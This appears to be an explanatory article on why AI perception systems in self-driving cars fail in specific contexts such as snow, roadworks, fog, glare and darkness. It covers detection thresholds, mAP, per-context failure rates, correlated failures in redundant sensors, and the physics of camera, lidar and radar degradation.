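# Context-Dependent Failure in AI Perception Systems

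## What a perception system does, and what counts as a context

An AI perception system turns sensor readings into a description of what objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. Carmakers build such systems to find lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signs. Radiologists use related software to look for disease in scans, and ecologists use it to identify animals in photographs from unattended cameras. Such software can be right almost everywhere it operates and still fail most of the time in a few surroundings. People can usually describe those surroundings in ordinary words, such as heavy snow or a lane closure, and the failures recur whenever the software encounters them again.

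A hypothetical self-driving car has correctly classified several thousand road signs in a city over the autumn. In January it turns into a street where a crew digging up a water main has put up a temporary stop sign. Overnight, wet snow has covered most of the sign's face. A human driver would probably make out the eight-sided outline, notice the cones and stop. The car drives on at the speed limit. Engineers are familiar with this hazard. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), an article from a German research institute, shows a snow-covered sign and warns that a car whose software misreads an obscured stop sign might speed up instead of braking.

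### What happens to the sign

Light from the sign reaches a camera, which records it as a grid of coloured pixels. Many automated cars also carry lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and software turns the measurements into a 3D map of the car's surroundings, according to *Evaluating Weather's Effects on the Accuracy of Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT). Radar does something similar with radio waves and has been used in cars the longest. Claims Journal's *Robot Cars Succumb to Snow Blindness as Driving Lanes Disappear* (2016) traces its use to 1999 and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

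The mix of sensors varies widely from car to car. *The Future of Mobility*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, contrasts Tesla's camera-only system with those of the robotaxi company Waymo and others, which add lidar and radar. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) ran two cars in one summer field test, one with eight cameras, a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, and the other with two cameras, a 360-degree lidar, three radars and a detailed lidar map. In the January street, the camera records a whitish octagon with some red along one edge. Lidar may well detect a flat plate on a post, but the camera has to supply the wording, because the letters are distinguished by colour and contrast.

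The pixels then go to a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting those numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the network produces a list of proposals, each with a box around part of the image, a class such as "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score comes from the same arithmetic as the class, and proposals scored at 0.9 aren't necessarily right nine times in ten.

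Engineers choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every proposal that scores below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Clean stop signs score above 0.9 and pass, but the snow-covered one scores 0.31 and is discarded. A threshold of 0.3 would keep it, but would also keep a red advertisement at 0.35 and the reflection of a tail lamp at 0.33, and the car would brake for both. No threshold can keep the snow-covered sign and reject the other two, because the snow has lowered the sign's score below theirs.

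Tracking software links the surviving proposals from one camera frame to the next, so the system can retain a sign that falls below the threshold for a single frame. But a sign that scores 0.31 in every frame never starts a track, because none of its proposals survive.

A stored map can help at this stage. The Minnesota centre explains that a car with lidar can use a digital map to locate itself relative to the lane boundaries, even when snow covers the road. To make such a map, engineers scan the streets in 3D and then painstakingly label the signs, traffic lights and buildings. If the map shows a permanent stop sign at a corner, the car can stop there even if the camera can't make out the sign. The map does not include the January sign because that sign only went up yesterday.

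Perception systems also use maps and earlier signs to check what the camera detects. In an example from Fraunhofer IKS, the camera detects a stop sign on a motorway just after a 120 speed limit sign, and the car should not brake because a stop sign there is unlikely. This reasoning is sensible, but it would apply equally to a genuine stop sign that a road crew had put up for the day.

The planner comes last and is the part of the software that chooses when to brake, speed up or change lane. In the Fraunhofer account, the car merges its sensor data into a model of the environment, uses the model to forecast what will happen next, and decides based on that forecast. The planner therefore works only from the model. In January the model contains an ordinary road, perhaps with an unidentified post beside it, and driving on is a reasonable decision given that model.

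Some systems do not separate these steps. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018), a survey of what makes driving hard for automated cars, describes a network trained to predict speed and steering angle directly. Such a network may produce no list of detected signs to inspect, which would make it much harder to tell which step caused the system to miss the stop sign.

### Misses, false detections and mAP

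A perception system fails when its output does not match what is there. A miss is a real object for which the system reports nothing above the threshold, as with the January sign. A false detection is a report of an object that does not exist. Snow can cause these too, since a lidar may register falling flakes as an obstacle and the car may brake for it. Software that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign makes both errors, a miss for stop signs and a false detection for speed limit signs.

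Researchers usually sum up a detector's performance with a single number, mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses and false detections over all confidence thresholds. The calculation goes class by class. A proposed box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of that class enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The evaluator ranks all the proposals by confidence and goes down the list, tracking recall, the share of real objects found so far, and precision, the share of proposals so far that were correct.

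Say a test set contains four stop signs, and the detector makes five proposals. From the most to the least confident, they are correct, correct, false, correct and false. The detector finds its first sign at a precision of 1, its second also at 1, and its third at 3/4, because three of the first four proposals were correct. It never finds the fourth sign, which contributes 0. The average precision for stop signs is the mean of these four values:

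(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

The mAP is the mean of these figures over all classes, though benchmarks differ in details such as how much overlap they require and how they smooth the curve. Because mAP covers all thresholds and a car on the road runs at only one, the score does not directly give the share of signs that a particular car will miss. The 0.69 would also be the same whether the fourth sign was under snow or far away.

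### Contexts and exposure

A context is a describable set of surroundings in which the system operates, such as heavy snow, low sun or a lane closure. It is broader than a scene, which Guo and colleagues, following earlier work, define as a snapshot of the environment and everyone in it. The context "temporary signs under snow" includes thousands of scenes, such as the January street at 8.15 in the morning.

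A context has to be described without reference to how the system performed. "Places where the detector misses signs" would be useless as a context, because the failure rate there is 100 per cent by definition and nobody could tell in advance whether a car was about to enter one. Many descriptions meet this requirement. Guo and colleagues list eight features of the environment that can make driving harder, including weather, illumination, road construction, lane markings and the shape of the road, and add the behaviour of other road users. They also point out that these factors affect one another. Snow, for example, hides lane markings and changes how people drive. A context can therefore be a combination of factors, and a system that works in snow and works at roadworks may still fail at roadworks in snow.

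Exposure is how much the system operates in a context, counted in miles, hours or encounters. Dividing the failures in a context by the exposure there gives the per-context failure rate. For example, if a car covers 20 miles of roadworks in a month, passes 60 temporary signs and misses 6 of them, its failure rate is one in ten signs, or 0.3 per mile. Encounters are the better unit for comparing how well the car reads temporary and permanent signs, because a mile of roadworks has more signs than a mile of open road.

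Distribution shift, which is easily confused with context, is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. A network trained on dry summer streets encounters a shift in its first winter. But a context can cause failures even without a shift. If engineers include enough snow scenes in the training set, there will be little or no shift, yet the network will still miss signs whose lettering is covered by snow.

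### Errors that recur and errors that do not

Every detector makes some random errors, as when momentary glare, an awkward angle or sensor noise pushes a score below the threshold. These can happen on any street, whereas a context-dependent error recurs whenever certain surroundings recur. The difference matters in tracking, where the software looks at the same sign over many frames. If it had a one-in-ten chance of missing the sign in each frame, and the frames were independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be one in ten billion. Repeated looks therefore remove almost all random errors, but they do little against packed snow, which is still on the sign in the tenth frame. Looking again from a second car, or from the same car the next morning, helps little for the same reason.

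Context-dependent errors arise without anyone trying to cause them. Deliberate tampering, such as putting a sticker on a sign to fool the software, is a separate matter with its own field of research. Fraunhofer IKS reasonably groups vandalism with dirt and overhanging branches, because all of them can degrade a camera image in much the same way. But a person who tampers with signs chooses where and when to do it, so the resulting failures depend on that person's intentions rather than on the weather or the road layout.

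### Who is driving

The harm a missed sign does depends on whether a person is watching the road. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human expected to watch. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and take over when needed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines the usual scale, which has six levels from 0 to 5. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, counts Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, although at Level 3 a person must still take the wheel when the system asks. The levels describe the role the designers gave the driver, regardless of what the driver does, so someone who stops paying attention while Level 1 cruise control is running is still the driver.

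Regulators increasingly write separate rules for assisted and automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, and that these do not cover assisted systems. China has issued one mandatory standard for each.

The distinction also affects who gets blamed when perception fails. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes an October 2025 crash in which a Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. That is fair with regard to the driver's duty, but the car's perception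 system also missed a stationary trailer, and a tally of crashes by primary cause would not show that failure.

The operational design domain of an automated driving system is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) its makers designed it for. A context in which the system perceives poorly is more worrying inside that domain than outside it, because the car will drive in it with nobody watching.

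### Seeing and deciding

When a car fails in a particular context, the fault may lie in the planner rather than in perception, because the planner can respond badly to a hazard that the software has detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), for example, states that a Waymo car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane it has detected. Often the car's behaviour doesn't show which of the two failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then went on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The slowing suggests that the software had detected the bus, but the car's movement doesn't show whether the software then stopped detecting the arm or gave it too little weight.

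Both faults can also occur together. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes the defect behind its 2026 recall over motorway roadworks as a failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" a wrong ranking of hazards. To measure perception by itself, an engineer has to compare the system's detections with what was on the road. Good behaviour can be misleading, because a car that stops correctly at a snow-covered sign may have stopped only because the car in front did.

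## How a good average can hide a dangerous context

To calculate a car's aggregate failure rate, an engineer compares its detections with what was really on the road over a year of driving, counts the failures, and divides them by the miles driven. The result is correct and often useful. But it can be low even if the car fails hundreds of times as often in one context as it does elsewhere, provided the car is seldom in that context.

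### The weighted average

Divide the miles into contexts that do not overlap and that together cover all the driving. Let p(c) be the share of the miles in context c, and r(c) the failure rate there. The aggregate failure rate R is

R = Σ p(c) · r(c)

where Σ means adding up over all the contexts. The formula needs no assumption about the system, because it only regroups the count. The failures in each context are its miles times its rate, and dividing their sum by the total miles gives R. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build a reliability estimate for neural networks in the same way. They cut the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how well the network holds up in each, and weight the cells by how often the application will supply inputs from them.

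The figures in the following example are invented. A car drives mostly on clear roads, sometimes in snow, and rarely through roadworks in snow. The row for snow excludes driving through roadworks.

| Context | Share of miles | Failures per million miles | Contribution to the aggregate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 98% | 1 | 0.980 | 62% |
| Snow | 1.9% | 5 | 0.095 | 6% |
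| Snow with roadworks | 0.1% | 500 | 0.500 | 32% |
| All driving | 100% | | 1.575 | 100% |

The aggregate rate of 1.575 failures per million miles looks close to the clear-road rate of 1. Yet about a third of the failures happen on a thousandth of the miles, where the failure rate is more than 300 times the aggregate.

If the same car moved to a city with long winters and a lot of winter roadworks, 88 per cent of its miles might be clear, 10 per cent in snow and 2 per cent in snow with roadworks. The three failure rates would stay the same, but the aggregate would rise to 0.88 + 0.5 + 10 = 11.38 per million, about seven times what it was.

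An aggregate can also improve while the worst context gets worse. Say a software update cuts the clear-road rate from 1 to 0.4 but doubles the snowy-roadworks rate from 500 to 1,000. In the original city, the aggregate falls from 1.575 to 1.487, so an engineer who watches only that figure would release the update. In the snowier city, the same update raises the aggregate from 11.38 to 20.85.

A per-context rate is still an average over everything the context includes. If the engineer had recorded only "clear" and "snow", the rate for all snow driving would have been 29.75 per million, high enough to be a warning but far below 500. How finely to divide the contexts is a matter of judgement, and each further division leaves fewer miles for estimating a rate. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a car's perception software is safe enough. It bounds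 the rate of dangerous misperceptions separately within each of a set of conditions, partly because the condition can change how errors in single camera frames combine. In the paper's example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns left in front of it.

Failure counts for each context are little help unless we also know how much the system operated in that context. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that 91.7 per cent of the driverless-car crashes it examined in California happened in clear weather and 2.8 per cent in rain. The crash rate in rain depends on how much the cars drove in it. If they drove 1 per cent of their miles in rain, their crash rate there was 2.8 times the average, and if they drove 10 per cent, it was less than a third of the average. The study had no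 data on how much the companies drove in each kind of weather, so it rightly does not compare the risks.

### When the better system has the worse average

The overall failure rate depends on the conditions a car drives in as well as on its perception system, so it can rank two systems in the wrong order. In an invented example, car X fails once per million miles in clear weather and 20 times per million in snow, and drives half its miles in each. Car Y fails twice per million miles in clear weather and 40 times per million in snow, but drives 95 per cent of its miles in clear weather. Y's overall rate is 3.9 failures per million miles and X's is 10.5, even though Y fails twice as often as X in both conditions.

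X: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 per million

Y: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 per million

Y appears far safer, although it fails twice as often as X in both kinds of weather. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Applying both cars' rates to the same mix of weather corrects this. X would have failed 1.95 times per million miles on Y's mix, half of Y's 3.9, and Y would have failed 21 times per million on X's mix.

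The example also shows how a company could improve its published record without changing its software. If X's owner moved most of the fleet to a sunny state, the aggregate would fall from 10.5 to 1.95, but the cars would be no better in snow.

Pooling data has misled people in road safety too. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) recounts a 2004 analysis by Gary Davis of the University of Minnesota, in which lowering a speed limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour seemed to increase accidents involving pedestrians. Residential streets, which have less traffic and fewer accidents, were the most likely to get the lower limit, so the analysis compared different kinds of street. That explanation doesn't fully account for the direction of the error, because quieter streets alone should have made the lower limit look safer. But the example does show why a comparison of two speed limits, or two cars, has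 to start with where each was used.

### Why two channels fail together

Engineers often respond to an unreliable detector by adding another. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million. Independence would also make testing easier, because showing that two channels are each fairly good takes far less driving than showing that one system is almost perfect.

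Channels can fail independently within each context without failing independently overall. Suppose that each channel misses 0.01 per cent of objects in 99 per cent of contexts, counted by exposure, and 50 per cent of objects in the rest, and that the channels fail independently within any one context.

- Average miss rate of each channel: 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051
- Joint misses predicted from the averages: 0.0051 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.000026, or about 1 object in 38,000
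- Joint misses that actually occur: 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025, or 1 object in 400

The two channels miss together about 96 times as often as their average miss rates would imply if their misses were independent. Adding the lidar only halves the misses, from 0.51 to 0.25 per cent, and almost all the remaining misses occur in the hard 1 per cent of exposure. If the camera has just missed something, the car is probably in the hard context, where the lidar has a 50 per cent chance of missing it too.

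Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general result at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their subject was critical software such as flight control, for which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. They let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, in effect the difficulty of that input. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

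average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance, which is never negative, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. Two separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In their example, two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

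Even small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter. In one hypothetical case, all the programs are right on the same inputs, nearly 99 per cent of the total, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduces failures by about two orders of magnitude, but the reduction would be more than five orders of magnitude if the programs failed independently. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five needed with independent failures.

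The outlook is better if the channels have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Their formula replaces the variance with the covariance of the two difficulties. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

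In a variant of the invented example, the camera misses half of all objects in low sun, the lidar misses half in heavy snow, and each context makes up 1 per cent of exposure. Each channel's average miss rate is still 0.51 per cent, but joint misses fall to about one object in a million, from one in 400 when both channels had high miss rates in the same context. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell the two cars apart.

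Both models concern programmers rather than sensors such as lidar, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, note that researchers have extended the models to common failures in systems without software. They also warn that using different physical sensors does not guarantee against coincident design faults in the processing behind them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends that a car have separate sensing channels, each able to drive it safely alone, so that mud on a camera lens does not disable everything. This works well for a local problem like mud, but less well in a snowstorm, which reaches every sensor on the car.

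Experiments have also found correlated errors in neural networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on small images such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, architecture and starting values to make the networks as different as possible. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The two channels that share a hard context in the example above have a correlation of about 0.49. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, but still less than fully independent errors would. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. The images were much simpler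 than road scenes and the paper presents its results as preliminary, so the 0.60 figure should not be assumed to hold for a camera and a radar on a road.

Redundancy can still help when failures aren't independent. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that also found useful gains despite dependent failures.

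Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how often channels fail together, because they cannot calculate this from the separate failure rates. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics, down to the level of single objects, for groups of detectors. Less groundwork exists for sensors. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on faults in cameras, lidar and radar and found that earlier studies had considered compound faults only marginally.

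### Average scores and rare disasters

Researchers usually rank perception models by their average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this habit as the main reason self-driving cars took so much longer than other uses of deep learning. The post argues that driving demands the reliability that people show in the worst cases. The best models level off at about 99.9 per cent accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits, and the test's 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous, are of little use for measuring higher accuracy. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. At a guessed 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions.

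Readers of the post objected that most driving decisions are not matters of life and death, and that a driver can usually correct a bad decision with the next one. They also pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles to allow for human mistakes, and that a driver who can't make sense of something ahead will slow down. These are fair objections to comparing a classifier's error rate with a death rate. But the point about correction applies much less to context-dependent errors, because a second look seldom removes them.

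The post also confuses two meanings of "worst case", the worst outcome and the worst context. One fatality per 100 million miles is a low rate of very bad outcomes, but it is an average over all drivers, roads and weather. It doesn't show how well people drive through roadworks in snow, where they may be many times worse than usual. Holding a car to the human standard in its worst context requires the human rate in that context.

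A sounder version of the argument compares benchmark scores with the failure rates that safety standards allow. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) notes that the best image classifiers of the time made more than one error per hundred images. A component that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours, and even the lowest automotive safety level is a thousand times stricter. The standards apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts, so the gap does not rule out neural networks. But given its size, a gain of a point or two on a benchmark is no evidence that a system is ready for the road.

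Lohn says that certifiers have to estimate how often a system will meet unusual conditions and how well it performs in them, which are the p and r of the weighted average. He degraded a thousand photographs with blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, in ten steps each, and ran five networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, and he disputes the common view that neural networks collapse as soon as conditions change. In all five networks, many small scattered patches, which he likens to snow, lowered accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. A gradual decline is better than a collapse for a car in light snow, but it also means that a single failure rate for "snow" averages over flurries and blizzards, whose mix varies from winter to winter.

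### Where the aggregate is the right number

If the mix of contexts is known and will stay the same, the aggregate failure rate per mile is the right number for predicting total failures. Multiplying it by the miles to be driven gives the expected count. If failures do more harm in some contexts than in others, each context's term in the sum needs to be weighted by the harm per failure, but the result is still an average.

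The average also matters morally. If human drivers, on the mix in the table, failed 3 times per million miles on clear roads, 6 times in snow and 20 times in snowy roadworks, they would fail about 307 times over 100 million miles. The automated car would fail about 158 times, with 48 more failures than human drivers in snowy roadworks and about 198 fewer everywhere else. Anyone who rejected the car because it fails 500 times per million miles in snowy roadworks would be accepting about 150 more failures overall, and the people hurt in those failures matter as much as anyone else.

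Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, as Gottschalk and colleagues quote it, adopted a standard of this kind. It considers approval justifiable only if automated systems promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human drivers, which it calls a "positive risk balance". A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* similarly defends the average, even though human statistics include drunk and tired drivers, because a robot that replaces all drivers replaces those too. The commenter adds that a robotaxi at first replaces mostly taxi drivers, who are probably sober. The right average therefore depends on which driving the car will take over.

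An average also helps engineers decide where to put their effort, because it weights each context by how often the car meets it. If the car always fails in a context it meets once in a billion miles, that context deserves less engineering effort than a small fault on clear roads.

All of this assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same, and a company that expands to a new city changes it. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that software's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The company would need per-context rates to make even a first estimate for the new city, as in the move from 1.575 to 11.38, and the snow and roadworks there would have to resemble those where it already operates.

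A change of season has the same effect even if no one moves. If all the snow in the original example falls in three months that make up a quarter of the year's miles, the car fails 3.3 times per million miles in those months and once per million in the other nine. The yearly average of 1.575 doesn't match the rate in either period. Winter also puts a whole fleet into the same context on the same day. Lohn notes that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against fleet-wide failures, and cars that all run the same software lack it.

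A dispatcher deciding whether to send a car out tonight already knows that it is snowing and that a crew has closed a lane on the route. The chance of a failure on a mile of that road is 1 in 2,000. The aggregate rate, about 1 in 635,000, describes a typical mile of the year and so greatly understates the risk on that road tonight.

The average failure rate also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the comparison with human drivers, the 198 failures avoided were spread across all road users, while the 48 extra ones were concentrated in a few places in bad weather. A road crew working through the winter encounters the car only in roadworks, often in snow. Replacing human drivers with the automated car would raise the failure rate the crew faces in those conditions from 20 to 500 per million miles.

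## What snow, fog, rain, glare and darkness do to the sensors

Weather can interfere with perception in the air between the car and an object, on the surface of the sensor, or in the scene itself. Fog and falling snow weaken a signal on its way to the sensor. Mud, ice or water on a lens blocks the signal. Snow on the ground can hide lane lines even from a clean camera in clear air. A snowstorm often causes all three problems at once, but they have different remedies. Driving closer to an object shortens the signal's path through fog or falling snow, and a wiper or heater clears a lens. Neither uncovers lane lines, which may stay buried long after the storm ends.

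### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they also scatter daylight from all around into it. The standard model, which goes back to the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder in 1924, adds the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The share of the object's light that gets through the fog is t, which shrinks as the distance d or β, a measure of the fog's density, increases. Every object fades towards the colour of the fog as it gets farther away.

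Two patches at the same distance, such as the letters and the background of a sign, receive the same added light, so the difference between them is multiplied by t. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast is left. If visibility is 50 metres, then exp(−50β) = 0.02, which gives β ≈ 0.078 per metre. At 30 metres, t = exp(−0.078 × 30) ≈ 0.10, so an object keeps about 10 per cent of its contrast.

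Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and in clear air it records the letters of a stop sign at 200 and the red background at 60. In fog with a brightness of 180, the camera records about 182 for the letters and 169 for the background from 30 metres away, a difference of 13 instead of 140. At 10 metres the difference rises to 64, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 20 metres between those points in less than 1.5 seconds.

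Software can stretch the 13 steps back out, but this also magnifies the random noise in the image. If noise typically shifts a pixel by 2 steps, the letters still stand out at 30 metres. But a pedestrian at the same distance in a grey coat, who differed from the background by only 20 steps in clear air, now differs by 2 and is lost in the noise.

Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and fewer than fog droplets. Close to the car, they briefly hide small patches of the image. These patches move from frame to frame, so tracking over several frames recovers much of what they hide. Further away, the flakes in heavy snowfall blur together and act much like fog.

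### Glare, darkness and a blocked lens

Glare can erase the difference in brightness between two parts of an image, which fog only reduces. Each pixel on a camera's sensor has a maximum, and anything brighter is recorded at the same value. If low sun pushes both the letters and the background of a sign past that limit, both are recorded as 255, and no later processing can recover the letters. A shorter exposure would keep the letters but make everything in the shade too dark. Many car cameras combine several exposures to record a wider range of brightness, but that range still has a limit. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which adds haze to the image. Engineers can predict when the sun will be low, because its position depends only on the date, the time and the place.

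Darkness degrades camera images mainly by making them noisy. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the signal is √N times as large as the noise. A lit street at night may get a thousandth of the light of an overcast day. With the same exposure, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √1000, or about 32. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture, since a car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Headlights help at short range, but the light reaching an object falls roughly with the square of the distance, and in fog much of the headlights' light scatters back into the camera.

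A drop of water on the lens distorts part of the image, and packed snow or mud blocks part of it completely. The blockage stays in the same place in every frame, so neither tracking nor driving closer can make up for it.

### How much camera detectors lose

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on a second dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The table shows how far each detector's mAP fell from its own score on clear images, as a range across the five.

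| Condition | Test images | Fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors. The score of the most accurate, YOLO11m, fell from 0.68 in clear weather to 0.32 at night. Most pedestrian errors were misses. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of pedestrians in clear daylight and 36 per cent at night. The share of its pedestrian detections that were correct barely changed, from 75 to 74 per cent.

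The size of the night loss is less certain than the ranking, because mAP gives every class equal weight and the night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Three of the detectors found just 5 of the 22 trucks. If the average covers only cars and pedestrians, YOLO11m's night loss halves, from 54 to 27 per cent, though night is still its worst condition.

The fog result seems inconsistent with the Koschmieder calculation, probably because much of the fog was thin, though the paper gives no visibility distances. If visibility is 500 metres, an object at 30 metres keeps 79 per cent of its contrast. All five detectors also scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather. Fog is very unlikely to have made buses easier to detect, so the small number of buses (23) or differences between the two datasets must be affecting the scores. The falls in the table therefore reflect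 different cameras and streets as well as the weather. They also reflect both a weaker signal and unfamiliar conditions, because the detectors had seen no snow or darkness in training.

### Lidar in snow, fog and rain

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works about as well at night as by day. But fog, rain and snow weaken its laser pulse both on the way to an object and on the way back. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, about 10 per cent of the pulse reaches an object 30 metres away, and about 10 per cent of the reflected light makes it back, so the return is roughly 1 per cent as strong as it would be in clear air. These figures assume that fog scatters the laser's infrared light about as strongly as visible light. Even in clear air, a return weakens with the square of the distance, so this one is as faint as a return from the same object at more than 300 metres on a clear day. The lidar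 may not detect it.

Flakes and droplets also reflect light straight back to the sensor, which engineers call backscatter. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulates a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo when a pulse produces several. An echo grows with the share of the beam that an object intercepts and shrinks with the square of its distance. A snowflake 6 metres away that intercepts a hundredth of the beam therefore returns as much light as an equally reflective car at 60 metres. If the flake's echo is slightly stronger, the lidar records a false point at 6 metres instead of a true one on the car.

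*DSOR* (2021) reviews modelling work that found most lidar points from snow lie close to the sensor. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) examined lidar scans from several winters in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Snow made up 0.7 to 28 per cent of the points in a scan, with an average of 9 per cent. Filtering it out raised the average precision of five detectors by 6.7 per cent, although detection scores also rose with heavier snowfall because the scenes differed in other ways. On a Canadian dataset with less snow and a coarser lidar, filtering made almost no difference.

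Snow is fairly easy to filter out of lidar data because snowflakes return so little light. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) removed most snow points by discarding every return weaker than 1 per cent of the maximum. But a filter can't restore points that the lidar never recorded. A distant dark car also returns little light, so raising the threshold much would delete real objects.

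Snow that has already settled can block a lidar's view when cars whirl it up. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, describes tests in Finland and Sweden in which one car followed another on a snowy road. The snow they whirled up left gaps in the lidar's view both ahead and behind. The gap ahead is more serious because the other car is there.

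Rain also produces some backscatter. It leaves a film of water on the road that reflects the pulse away from the car like a mirror, so the lidar loses points on the road surface.

### Radar

Radar can work through bad weather because its waves are long. Car radars mostly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, some 400 times the size of a typical fog droplet, so the droplets scatter little of the signal. A lidar's infrared waves are about a tenth of the droplet's size and scatter strongly. Large raindrops and wet snowflakes are closer to the radar wavelength, so a downpour weakens radar, and a layer of wet snow on the sensor's cover can block it. Lighting does not affect radar. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave.

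Radar lacks detail. The radar used for K-Radar, a dataset recorded in weather from clear to heavy snow, divides its 107-degree view into one-degree steps. At 60 metres, each step is about a metre wide, which is wider than a pedestrian. The lidar in the Michigan recordings has steps of 0.17 degrees, or about 18 centimetres at that distance. Radar also records no colour or lettering, so a stop sign and a blank metal plate look alike in its data.

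Radar's poor detail can also lead engineers to discard good signals. *Influence of Autonomous and Partially Autonomous Vehicles on Minnesota Roads* (Espindola, Alexander and Rajamani, 2023) describes a test car whose software filtered slow-moving objects out of the radar data so that it would not mistake an overhead sign for a stopped vehicle. The car had to use lidar to follow another car below 5 mph. Radar filtered this way gives no warning of a broken-down lorry, however strong the reflection.

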